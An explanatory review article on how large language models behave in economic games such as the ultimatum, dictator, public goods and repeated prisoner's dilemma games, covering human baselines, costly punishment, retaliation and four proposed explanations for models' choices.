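# Costly punishment and retaliation by language models in economic games

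## The games and what counts as costly punishment

Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower another player's payoff. Economists have studied it in people since the early 1980s, mostly with short games for real money in which one player can treat another unfairly and somebody can then pay to reduce the offender's payoff. More recently, researchers have put large language models into the same games. These models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies have begun to let them make decisions and purchases on people's behalf, so how they respond to unfairness has some practical importance. In studies so far, some models punish unfairness more than people do, some almost never punish it, and some punish the player who behaved well.

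The games differ in who can punish, how much punishing costs, and whether the players will meet again. For each game, standard economic theory predicts what players would do if they cared only about their own payoff and expected the same of everyone else. Each game also has a human baseline, which is the result people gave in the same or a closely similar experiment. The human baseline is usually far from the theoretical prediction.

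### The dictator and ultimatum games

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a second player, who cannot respond. A self-interested dictator would keep everything, but most people give something. A meta-analysis of more than 41,000 individual games found that dictators gave away about 28% of the money on average, with 36% keeping everything and 17% splitting it equally. Fear of the recipient's response cannot explain these gifts, so the game isolates generosity and serves as a control for games in which the second player can respond.

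In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum, usually called the pie, and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder accepts, both receive the proposed shares; if not, both get nothing. Rejection is costly punishment because the responder gives up the offered share to deny the proposer the rest. A responder who rejects $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to take $8 away from the proposer, while one who rejects $4 gives up $4 to take away only $6. Punishing a mildly unfair proposer therefore costs the responder much more per dollar taken away than punishing a greedy one.

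A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount possible. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, point out that every division of the money can be an equilibrium. For example, if the responder were bound to refuse anything under half, the proposer's best offer would be half. Theorists discard equilibria that rest on empty threats like this one, because once a low offer has arrived, the responder gains by accepting it.

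Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982) ran the first experiment, in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, and people did not follow the prediction. In the results Falk reports in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, which come from only 21 pairs, proposers offered 37% of the pie on average, and seven offered exactly half. When the experienced players returned a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders rejected five of the 21 offers. Thousands of later experiments have found the same pattern. According to Güth and Kocher, proposers typically offer 40 to 50%, and responders almost always accept that much, but acceptance falls quickly towards zero once the offer drops below 20%.

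These figures need care as a yardstick, for two reasons. First, human offers depend on the set-up. When experimenters auctioned off the two roles and proposers paid about twice as much for theirs as responders did, equal splits nearly vanished and offers settled around a third of the pie. Second, the overall rejection rate depends on which offers are made. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) takes a mean offer of 40% and a rejection rate of 16% from meta-analyses as the human standard for models to meet. But 16% is an average over the offers people happened to make, most of which were decent. If a model plays both roles and makes generous proposals, its responders will reject very little, even if they would readily reject a bad one.

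Experimenters get around this either by presenting responders with a fixed schedule of offers or by asking for the minimum acceptable offer, the smallest share a responder says it will accept. The second method assumes that anyone who accepts 30% would also accept 40%. This is true of most people, though a few reject offers of more than half.

Why would anyone reject free money? One influential answer is that people dislike being behind. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, built this dislike into a formula. For a responder who ends up with less than the proposer, it reads:

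utility = own payoff − α × (proposer's payoff − own payoff)

The number α measures how much each unit of shortfall hurts. (The full model has a second term for the discomfort of being ahead, which plays no part when the offer is low.) Let the pie be 1 and the offer a share s below one half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, so the shortfall is 1 − 2s and accepting is worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting leaves both players with nothing, no shortfall, and a utility of zero. The responder therefore rejects whenever s is smaller than α(1 − 2s), which rearranges to

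s < α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25% of the pie. A responder with α = 0 accepts any offer, and one with α = 2 rejects anything below 40%. Inverting the formula gives α = m/(1 − 2m) for a minimum acceptable offer of m, so people and language models can be compared on the same scale. The threshold stays below one half however large α is, so a responder that insists on more than an equal share must have some other reason.

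### Second-party and third-party punishment

Rejecting an offer is a blunt way to express displeasure because it destroys the whole sum being divided. Other experiments let players choose how much to punish. Costly punishment is called second-party when the punisher is the person who was wronged, and third-party when the punisher is an observer. In the usual third-party design, a dictator has 100 points and may give some to a recipient who has none. An observer has 50 points and can spend them to reduce the dictator's total by three points for each point spent. A self-interested observer spends nothing, because the dictator's choice does not affect the observer's points and punishing earns none.

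Of 22 students in Zurich who played the observer for money, roughly 60% fined dictators who gave less than half, and the fines grew with the shortfall. A dictator who gave nothing lost 42 points on average, which left 58. An equal split would have left 50, so third-party punishment reduced the gain from giving nothing but did not quite eliminate it.

Victims punish more harshly than outsiders. In a companion experiment that put the two in matching positions, short-changed recipients fined the dictator about 13.6 points for every ten withheld, while outsiders fined the dictator about 6.2. Only the recipients' fines exceeded the amount the dictator had kept. A victim who punishes may be defending a norm or may simply want to get even, and the game can't show which. Outsiders have no grievance to settle, so experimenters regard third-party punishment as the clearer sign of a fairness norm.

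### Public goods games with punishment

A public goods game tests whether people will contribute to something that benefits their whole group when each would rather the others contributed. In the version Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter used in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), four players receive 20 tokens each and simultaneously decide how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, whether or not they contributed. A contributed token therefore earns the group 1.6 tokens but returns only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

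If all four players put in everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If one of them puts in nothing, the pot holds 60 and each player receives 24 from it. The player who held back also keeps the original 20, for a total of 44. A player who shares in the common good but contributes little or nothing is called a free rider. Here the free rider gains 12 tokens by not contributing. Because free riding is profitable whatever the others do, self-interested players would be expected to contribute nothing and end with 20 tokens each.

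Herrmann and colleagues then added a second stage, in which players see one another's contributions and can buy deduction points. Each point costs the punisher one token and removes three from the target. Four points cancel the 12 tokens a player gains by free riding, and a fifth makes free riding a net loss.

| Outcome | Free rider earns | Other three earn together | Whole group earns |
|---|---|---|---|
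| All four contribute | no free rider | 96 | 128 |
| One free rider, no punishment | 44 | 72 | 116 |
| One free rider, 4 points | 32 | 68 | 100 |
| One free rider, 5 points | 29 | 67 | 96 |

As the last column shows, every punishment point destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from the target, so punishment makes the group poorer in the round in which it happens. It can make up for this loss only by changing what people contribute later, and a one-shot game among anonymous strangers has no later rounds. A contributor who spends two of their 24 tokens on punishing the free rider is left with 22 and gets nothing in return. Even a contributor who expected some benefit would prefer that one of the other two contributors paid for the punishment. Self-interested players therefore never punish in a one-shot game, and because free riders can work this out, the possibility of punishment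 should make no difference to contributions.

Contributions are much higher when players can punish each other. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) had 112 students play ten rounds with punishment and ten without. The return on the pot was again 0.4, but the cost of punishment was different. Each point cut the target's earnings by 10%, and the punisher paid from one token for a single point to 30 tokens for ten. Groups stayed together in some sessions and were reshuffled every round in others, so that a punisher had almost no chance of meeting the same player again and couldn't tell if it happened. Without punishment, final-round contributions fell to 1.9 tokens out of 20 in the reshuffled groups and 3.2 in the fixed ones. With punishment, they were 12.3 and 18.2.

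Students in the reshuffled groups kept paying to fine others even though the fines could not benefit them. They punished a player more heavily the further that player's contribution fell below the average of the others. Fehr and Gächter attribute this punishment to anger at free riders. *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* describes a design in which experimenters waited until the last round to give players information about what the others had done. The amount of punishment did not change significantly, which supports the view that people do not punish only to improve others' later behaviour. Reviewing the wider evidence, Fehr and Charness (2024) conclude that a large majority of people care in some way about what others receive.

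People do not always punish the free rider, though. Herrmann and colleagues ran their game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities and found antisocial punishment, which is costly punishment of players who contributed more than the punisher, in every city. Their count also includes punishment of players who contributed the same amount as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in Muscat and Athens players spent about as much on punishing the generous as on punishing free riders. Revenge seems to be a large part of the explanation, since players who had been fined in one round were more likely to punish high contributors in the next, presumably guessing who had fined them. Antisocial punishment was also harsher in countries where people are more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging and where the rule of law is weak.

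Average contributions with punishment ranged from 18 tokens in Boston to 5.7 in Athens, and cities with more antisocial punishment contributed less, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and had no significant effect in the other five. So a claim that a language model punishes more or less than people needs to specify which people. A model that fines generous contributors is doing something that some people also do, even if it looks perverse compared with the Boston students.

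### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is a public goods game with two players who must contribute everything or nothing (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004, *Social Norms and Human Cooperation*). Each chooses either to cooperate or to defect, which benefits oneself at the other's expense. With the payoffs that Bin Tareaf and many others use, two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting earns more whether the other player cooperates (5 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0), so a self-interested player defects.

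Repeating the game a known number of times does not change the prediction. Both players defect in the last round because no rounds follow it. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People nonetheless cooperate a fair amount, though their cooperation declines over the rounds and defection rises in the final one.

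This game measures retaliation: harming, or ceasing to cooperate with, a player because that player harmed or defected on oneself. Retaliation resembles costly punishment, but it can raise the retaliating player's own score. Against a partner who keeps defecting, a player who switches from cooperating to defecting gets 1 point in that round instead of 0, while the partner gets 1 instead of 5. The player loses points by retaliating only if the partner was about to return to cooperation and the retaliation prevents it.

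Retaliation can also increase a player's own payoff over the longer run, which punishment among strangers cannot. A player who defects on a cooperator immediately gains 2 points. If the partner retaliates, the first defector loses 2 points in each round of mutual defection that follows, compared with continued cooperation. One such round cancels the gain and a second turns it into a loss, so the prospect of retaliation gives even a selfish player a reason to cooperate, provided that both players expect enough further rounds. An agent that retaliates here may therefore be acting only to increase its own payoff, whereas one that gives up points to punish in a one-shot game must have some other motive, if it has understood the rules.

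Forgiveness, the opposite of retaliation, means cooperating with a player who defected in the previous round. Researchers measure it as the probability of cooperating after such a defection. A player who always retaliates scores 0, and one who cooperates half the time scores 0.5.

Observers can also punish in this game, and a dislike of being behind does not fully explain why they do. Of 24 Zurich students who watched a one-shot version, 46% paid to punish a player who had defected on a cooperator. But 21% also punished players who had defected on each other, even though the observer held 40 points and each player held 25. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, an observer who is already ahead has no reason to pay to widen the gap, but some did, though they spent little.

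### How a language model plays

Researchers have a language model play one of these games by giving it the rules in a text prompt and asking for a decision. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, did this for the ultimatum game in a few sentences. They told the model playing the responder the sum and that a rejection would leave both sides with nothing, then asked for the lowest share it would accept and why. The model had to answer in a fixed template that a program could read. They repeated each version of the question 50 times, clearing the model's context between repetitions so that no answer could influence the next, and discarded incomplete or inconsistent replies, such as divisions that did not add up to the total. They had started with 100 repetitions but halved the number because the answers varied so little.

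Repeated games need a program to collect the choices after each round, calculate the payoffs, and add the history to the next prompt. In Bin Tareaf's prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a model play ten rounds with a memory of the last five. Most of the models completed 30 of these ten-round runs in the basic version of the game.

Fehr and Gächter's students earned $34 on average, but a model is not paid. Its points have no value to it unless the prompt gives them value, for instance by instructing it to earn as much as possible. The "cost" of punishing is therefore only text, and researchers disagree about how well this unpaid play predicts what a model does in other settings.

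The kind of model matters as much as the wording. Developers start with a base model, which is trained only to predict text and so continues a description of a game the way similar documents tend to continue. They then train it to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant. Most of these studies use the resulting instruction-tuned models. Much of that further training relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. A reasoning model is also trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and in an ultimatum game that reasoning may well include the textbook argument for accepting one cent.

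Researchers also choose the persona and the sampling temperature. A persona is a character or set of traits that the prompt tells the model to adopt, such as a selfish trader or a 40-year-old nurse. The sampling temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each word. Near zero, a model gives almost the same reply every time; at 0.7, Bin Tareaf's usual value, the replies vary more. This variation differs from that in a human experiment, because fifty replies from one model under one prompt are more like one person answering fifty times than fifty people answering once. A 16% rejection rate among students mostly reflects that some students are much harder to please than others.

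## Four explanations of how language models punish

Researchers offer four main explanations for how language models punish, or why they fail to. Models may have absorbed fairness norms from human writing. They may be calculating their own payoff. Their training as helpful assistants may have made them accommodating. Or they may recognise a well-known experiment and produce the response that usually goes with it. Several researchers support more than one explanation, and most offer theirs tentatively.

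### Absorbed norms

Language models learn from human writing, much of which passes judgment on unfairness. A model could learn from it that unequal splits are wrong and that wrongdoers deserve punishment. It would then punish when a game presents an unequal split and an option to punish. Araujo and Uhlig give a similar explanation for what they call "Human Mode", in which a model behaves as people do in experiments and rejects low offers. They attribute this behavior to the fact that human text dominates the training data.

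In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) add emotion to this account. They propose that an unfair split produces something like a negative emotional state in the model, which then leads it to punish, as anger does in people. Their best evidence comes from a third-party punishment game in which models punished more when they were asked to rate their feelings than when they were not. They argue that patterns inherited from the training text could not explain this result, but that inference is too strong. Once a model has written that it is strongly displeased, punishing becomes a more likely continuation, whether or not anything like an emotion preceded the report. The experiment establishes that the report affects the decision, but not what, if anything, the report describes.

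A model that learned fairness from people can still punish more than they do. Liu and colleagues suggest that because a model has nothing real at stake, it falls back on a learned rule, "punish unfairness", and adjusts little for the cost or the size of the offence. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder that rejects 49% of the pie must have an α above 24.5, meaning that it minds each dollar of shortfall more than losing $24 of its own. That is far from an ordinary dislike of being behind, so a fixed rule against unequal splits is a simpler description of a model that behaves this way.

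The rule and the emotional state are a little hard to reconcile, since Liu and colleagues also argue that the decisions do not come from a fixed policy. They leave open what happens inside the model, and they write of "emotion-like" processes without claiming to have located one. They regard the models' weak attention to cost as a deficit and do not present strict enforcement as a success.

### Calculated self-interest

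A model that works through the payoffs of a one-shot game step by step can find the self-interested answer, which is to contribute nothing, accept any positive offer and never pay to punish. A model that replies at once might not look for it. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason before deciding whether to contribute to a public good. In one example they describe, the model clarified the objective, compared the consequences of cooperating and defecting, and finished by considering uncertainty and ensuring its own interest, although the instructions had not told it to pursue that interest.

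Li and Shirado's main evidence on punishment comes from comparing reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same companies. The reasoning models cooperated less in every family, and in some families they also punished less. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) relies partly on the reasons models wrote for their choices in a public goods game. Models whose cooperation collapsed tended to cite the advantages of free riding and the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Models that kept cooperating wrote more about the benefit to the group.

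Calculation makes a player selfish only if the player's goal is its own payoff, and neither study's prompts supplied a goal. In a public goods game, a model that maximizes its own total will keep its tokens, while one that maximizes the group's total will contribute them. But punishment in a one-shot game lowers both totals, so a model that calculates carefully should stop punishing strangers whichever of these goals it has.

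This makes the explanation more convincing for punishment than for giving, but also makes the exceptions harder to dismiss. Li and Shirado report that the effect of reasoning on punishment varied with the game and the model family, and some reasoning models punished more than their non-reasoning counterparts. They added reasoning to a single model only in experiments that measured contributions. For punishment, they compared separate models, which may also differ in other ways.

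Li and Shirado point out that reasoning does not have to make models selfish, since a model might see the immediate gain from free riding at once and choose to cooperate after more thought. They took their title from Rand, Greene and Nowak, who found that people who decided faster were more likely to cooperate, though others dispute the interpretation of this finding. Li and Shirado speculate that models show the same pattern because reasoning techniques draw partly on programs built to beat professionals at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss, but they did not test this idea. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn against reading the models' free riding as evidence of intent.

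### Trained accommodation

Developers train chatbots to give answers that people like, and people tend to like politeness, generosity and agreement. A model could carry these habits into a game even though nobody trained it to play one. It would then give generously, accept poor offers, choose to reward rather than fine, and forgive quickly.

Araujo and Uhlig suggest that training on human feedback may cause what they call "Altruistic Mode", in which some models offered the other player well over half the pie. The models' stated reasons fit this suggestion. Many treated a rejected offer as the outcome to avoid, and gave money away to be on the safe side. But Araujo and Uhlig did not compare any model before and after that training. They also found that the same model could be altruistic or hard-headed depending on the stake or the kind of opponent, so the behavior they describe is not a general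 kindness. Most of their responders accepted low offers. Araujo and Uhlig call this "Spock Mode", after the strictly logical character in *Star Trek*, but an accommodating responder would also accept low offers.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well base models and their assistant versions predicted what people had done in repeated games such as bargaining and the prisoner's dilemma. The base models predicted better. Shapira and colleagues conclude that assistant training shifts a model towards behaviour that people approve of and away from behaviour that people actually show, including bluffing and retaliation. This supports the proposed mechanism only indirectly, because the study tested whether models could predict people's choices, not whether the models themselves retaliate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues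 provide more direct evidence. Every model they tested leaned towards rewards, whereas people had leaned towards punishments, but they did not test base models.

Two findings count against a simple version of the explanation. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had base models and their further-trained versions play repeated games against copies of themselves. When players could see a long history, the further-trained versions cooperated less on average than the base models. Players could not pay to punish in these games, and a player can stop cooperating for reasons other than retaliation, but accommodating players should have cooperated more. Li and Shirado also found that some of the models that shared most readily punished readily too, so a generous model is not necessarily lenient.

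### Retrieved responses

The ultimatum game and the prisoner's dilemma appear in many papers and textbooks. A model trained on this literature may recognise the kind of game in a prompt and give the response associated with it, without working out what the specific payoffs imply.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) develops this idea with a theory of how deeply people reason about one another. Suppose everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others and guesses around 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to do that and picks two thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects guesses of 33 and picks 22. Higher levels pick ever lower numbers, approaching the equilibrium of zero. Human groups contain a mix of levels, and in repeated games people revise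 their choices as they see what others do.

Contributions by Teo's models mostly clustered at one or two levels. In a repeated public goods game, they did not decline over the rounds as people's do. Teo therefore calls the models static and argues that each one retrieves its contribution level based on the category of game. The largest model contributed more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end, as it should in theory, but telling it that the current round was the last made almost no difference. A player who worked out the incentives would have responded to both. Teo's evidence on punishment also supports this view. Players who had just paid a fine were not noticeably more likely to fine others, and some models fined high contributors in the first round, before anyone had grounds for revenge.

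Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the published result was no longer the profitable one. In one version of the ultimatum game, the responder received a fixed sum for rejecting, so it was more profitable to refuse any smaller offer. Only the one model trained to reason set its threshold accordingly. Another model began to reject offers below a threshold close to the one usually reported for people, although a higher threshold would have been more profitable. Bin Tareaf also found that listing the same two actions in the opposite order greatly reduced cooperation in two models, an effect that a lasting attitude towards unfairness would not produce.

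Retrieval and instability are separate claims, though, because a model could retrieve the same response every time. Teo's models were, if anything, too stable within a game. There is also some evidence against retrieval. In Bin Tareaf's tests, whether a model could name the experiment was unrelated to how it played. Araujo and Uhlig considered a "Parrot Mode", in which models copy responses from the experimental literature, and concluded from the reasons the models gave that such copying played little or no part. This is weak evidence, because a model can copy without mentioning its source. Both Teo and Bin Tareaf used fairly small open models, and neither claims to have shown what happens inside them. Teo allows that larger models may be able to reason backwards from the final round.

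### Where the explanations fit together

Most of the explanations concern different stages of training, so more than one can be true of the same model. The original training text contains fairness norms and descriptions of games. Human feedback may then make the model more accommodating, and training to reason may make it more calculating. Li and Shirado, for example, attribute the generosity of models that answer at once to human feedback, and the greed of models that deliberate to reasoning techniques. Teo similarly suggests that instruction tuning brings out a tendency to cooperate, while greater size makes a model play closer to the equilibrium.

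Absorbed norms and retrieved responses both come from the training text, but only norms should carry over to an unfamiliar game with unusual payoffs. Retrieval can also be mistaken for calculation, since a model may repeat the textbook argument for accepting a one-cent offer without deriving it.

The explanations still conflict, since a model that has absorbed fairness norms should punish an unfair player and an accommodating one should not. Researchers also disagree about how reasoning affects punishment. Liu, Dai and colleagues found that reasoning made models more sensitive to cost and more like people in their behavior, but the models still punished heavily, which they should not have done if self-interested calculation governed the choice.

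The table lists what each explanation predicts on its own, including some predictions that the researchers have not spelled out. Calculation and accommodation both predict that a player will accept a low offer, so acceptance cannot distinguish them. Games in which punishment is free can help, because a self-interested player has no reason to avoid punishing, whereas an accommodating player would still hold back.

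| Test | Absorbed norms | Calculated self-interest | Trained accommodation | Retrieved responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low ultimatum offers | Rejects them, perhaps even when they are only slightly unequal | Accepts any positive offer | Accepts them to avoid conflict | Uses the human threshold or the textbook answer, even if rejecting starts to pay |
| A rising cost of punishment | Punishes less, or hardly changes if it follows a strict rule | Stops as soon as punishing strangers costs anything | Rarely punishes, even for free | Changes little, because it does not weigh the cost |
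| A punishment stage in a public goods game | Fines free riders, and contributions rise | Fines only if later contributions will repay the cost | Contributes generously and rarely fines | Fines in a fixed pattern, whatever happened in earlier rounds |
| One isolated defection in a repeated game | Retaliates, then forgives if the partner cooperates again | Retaliates only if doing so raises its later payoff | Forgives at once | Plays a familiar strategy, however many rounds remain |
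| A change of wording that leaves payoffs alone | No change while the unfairness is still plain | No change | Punishes less if the wording makes punishment sound harsher | May change sharply if the game becomes easier or harder to recognise |

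## Which offers models reject in the ultimatum game

### Early experiments

Experiments from 2022 and 2023 suggested that the larger language models reject unfair offers much as people do. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) gave several OpenAI models short stories in which one named person offers another a share of $10, ranging from nothing to the full amount. Each story stopped just before the decision, at words such as "Ms. Huang decides to", and the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "accept" and "reject". They repeated each offer with 10,000 pairs of names.

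The largest model, text-davinci-002, followed the human pattern closely. It almost always accepted offers of half or more, and rarely accepted offers of $1 or nothing. The smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer.

These results show that text-davinci-002 could predict a person's decision, but the experiment didn't test which offers the model would accept itself. Its training text also almost certainly described the game and its usual results. Aher and colleagues guarded against this in their other experiments by inventing new versions, but they used the standard ultimatum game. Some of the detailed results also may not match how people behave. Male characters accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while female characters accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. Human studies disagree about whether such a difference exists.

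Models can predict the average person more easily than they can reproduce the differences between people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models with records of thousands of people who had played economic games or answered personality surveys, and found that general-purpose models underestimated how much people vary. In the ultimatum game, the share of people who accept rises gradually with the offer because people have different thresholds. If everyone had the same threshold, the share would jump from zero to 100% at that point.

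Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had GPT-4 play both roles for five rounds, with $100 to divide in each round and the same partner throughout. Every prompt told the model to act like a human who maximizes payoffs and thinks strategically, and to either be selfish or care about fairness. Responders told to care about fairness rejected 18% of offers from selfish proposers. In the other three pairings, the rejection rate was 5% or less.

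The 18% is close to the human average of 16%, but most of these rejections were a form of bargaining. They peaked in the third round, where GPT-4 mentioned the hope of better offers later in all 72 of its explanations for rejecting. In the final round, when rejecting could no longer lead to a better offer, responders rejected one offer in 400 games. Low offers were still common, since responders accepted 322 offers of $30 or less in the last two rounds. Rejecting in the final round would have been costly punishment in the strict sense, and GPT-4 hardly ever did it, even with the fairness trait.

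Rejection probably didn't pay as a bargaining tactic either. Selfish proposers who faced a fairness-minded responder raised their next offer by about $5 after a rejection and cut it by about $3 after an acceptance. On those averages, rejecting an offer in the third round instead of accepting it would add about $8 to each of the two remaining offers, or $16 in total, so it would lose money if the rejected offer was more than about $16.

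### The minimum acceptable offers of six models

Araujo and Uhlig asked six models, without assigning them a character, for their minimum acceptable offer in a one-shot game with $10, $100, $1,000 or $10,000 to split. The proposer was either a person or another AI, and the model either played for itself or advised a human player. None of the six was among the strongest models available. Five were open models that the researchers ran on a laptop, and the sixth was OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

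The table shows each model's average minimum and the α it implies under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, where α measures how much a responder minds each dollar of shortfall. The next two columns show the minimum at the smallest and largest pies, calculated from the trend Araujo and Uhlig fitted to the answers. The last column shows the average share the model offered as proposer.

| Model | Average minimum | Implied α | Minimum for $10 | Minimum for $10,000 | Average offer as proposer |
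|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.23% | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0.12 | 6% | 14% | 44.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8% | 0.15 | 20% | 3% | 23.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 distillation, 32B | 16.5% | 0.25 | 24% | 4% | 33.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 36.3% | 1.3 | 43% | 29% | 67.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.7% | 7.1 | 46% | 47% | 62.3% |

The DeepSeek entry is a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

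For Gemma 3, α is 0.118 / (1 − 2 × 0.118), or 0.15, so a dollar of shortfall counts as much as losing 15 cents. It counts as much as losing $7.10 for Mistral and about a fifth of a cent for GPT-5 mini. Araujo and Uhlig treat 25% as a reasonable minimum acceptable offer for a human responder, which corresponds to an α of 0.5. Four of the models have a lower α than that and two have a higher one. The highest α is roughly 3,000 times the lowest.

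However, the formula exaggerates differences near an equal split. Moving Mistral's average up or down by two standard errors, which is less than one percentage point, changes its α to about 10 or 5.5. An answer of exactly 50% gives no finite α. Mistral often insisted on an equal split, so a rule of rejecting anything below half describes its behavior better than a very strong dislike of getting less than the other player.

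As responders, Mistral and Llama 3.2 were closer to what Araujo and Uhlig call Human Mode than to Spock Mode, which the other models followed, though people usually accept less than half. Altruistic Mode appeared only among proposers. In that role, Llama 3.2 and Mistral offered more than 60% on average. Llama 3.3 switched modes with the setting. It offered nearly everything when it played for itself against another AI, but its average offer was more than 70 points lower when it advised a person.

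### How the stake and the opponent change the minimum

Gemma 3 and the DeepSeek model would accept a much smaller share of a large pie than of a small one, but their minimum in dollars rose. Gemma's went from about $2 of a $10 pie to about $310 of a $10,000 pie. A fixed α cannot produce the drop in share, because multiplying the pie by 1,000 multiplies both the responder's gain and the shortfall by 1,000, so the share at which they balance stays the same.

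People depart from the formula in the same direction. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) describes an experiment that Andersen and colleagues ran with 916 villagers in northeast India. The pies ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees (roughly 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages), and responders became less likely to reject low offers as the pie grew. A villager who rejected an offer of 10% of the largest pie gave up about a month's pay. A model gives up nothing at any stake, so it can only be reacting to the number in the prompt, perhaps because people write differently about large sums.

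When Llama 3.3 played for itself against another AI, its minimum rose instead, from about 2% of a $10 pie to more than half of a $10,000 one. In the other three settings, its minimum fell from about 7% of the smallest pie to almost nothing of the largest. Its average of 10% describes none of the four settings well. The same is true of Llama 3.2's average. Its minimum was generally at least half when a person was involved, but in the game between two AIs it was about 23% of $10 and a progressively smaller share of the larger pies.

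Whether the proposer was a human or an AI also mattered, but the direction of the effect differed between models. After controlling for pie size and whether the model was advising someone, the DeepSeek model required about 6 percentage points more from a human proposer than from an AI, while Llama 3.3 required about 15 points less.

Some of the gap between the model's answers when advising a person and when playing for itself may come from the wording of the prompts. The prompt asked for the lowest share "that I should accept" when the model advised a person, and for the lowest share it "would accept" when it played for itself. The first wording requests a recommendation and the second a prediction or a preference, so the two cases differ in the question as well as in who gets the money.

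Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, and found much more agreement among them. All five set their minimum share 11 to 26 percentage points higher when they acted for a person, and lowered it as the amount to be divided grew. This suggests that the widely used chatbots resemble each other more than Araujo and Uhlig's six models did. But it doesn't rule out an effect of wording, because changing "would" to "should" could push every model in the same direction.

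### Stated minimums and actual decisions

Stating a minimum acceptable offer is different from responding to an actual offer, partly because asking for a minimum assumes that the model has one. Any number a model gives will look like a threshold, even if the model would accept or reject actual offers regardless of their size. When Bin Tareaf presented twelve models with a fixed schedule of offers, three showed no threshold.

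A stated minimum can also be a bargaining position. If the proposer learns the minimum before making an offer, a purely self-interested responder should name a high figure, because the proposer has to meet it to earn anything. If the proposer never learns it, a high figure only risks losing money. Araujo and Uhlig did not specify in their prompts whether the proposer would learn the minimum, so Mistral's 47% might express a norm of equal division or be advice to start high. Having the model respond to an actual offer removes this ambiguity, at least in a one-shot game, because the responder can no longer influence the offer.

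The answer format may also matter. Araujo and Uhlig's template required a rationale before the minimum, so even a model with no training in long reasoning wrote a short argument first. Asking a model to explain its lowest acceptable share encourages the textbook argument that something is better than nothing. Aher and colleagues' models could not give an argument because they had to continue the story with a single word.

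These differences make it risky to combine the two kinds of result. A model that states a minimum of 10% might still reject an actual offer of 20%, and only testing the same model both ways would show how often that happens. Asking about each offer separately also gives a probability of acceptance for each one, which shows whether the model has a sharp cut-off, a gradual one or none.

### Whether models expect others to reject

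A proposer who expects unfair offers to provoke punishment should give more in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, where the other player cannot respond. Polachek and colleagues used this comparison to test ten models. They adapted the Indian experiment's instructions, added a fifth pie of 200,000 rupees, and asked each model for 150 offers in every condition. They also varied whether the proposer already had some money.

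Only five of the ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than when the other player could not refuse: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except with the largest pie), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave more when the other player could not refuse. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these last five models failed to grasp the difference between the games.

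That conclusion may be too harsh, because a model that took the instructions at face value had little reason to expect rejection. According to the instructions, a responder who wants to earn as much as possible should accept any positive offer, and a proposer who expects this should offer the minimum. Andersen and colleagues wrote that passage to draw out low offers, and the villagers offered only 19% on average. But the passage doesn't explain why five models gave more in the dictator game, whose instructions also recommended the smallest possible gift.

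The size of the offers also varied between models. In the ultimatum game, GPT-5.1 offered 45% on average, Claude Opus 4.1 offered 20% and Gemini 1.5 Pro offered 2%. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and its most common offer in the ultimatum game was one rupee, even though its written reasoning discussed how little it could offer without being refused. In one example, the reasoning mentioned that people in experiments tend to offer 30 to 40% to avoid rejection.

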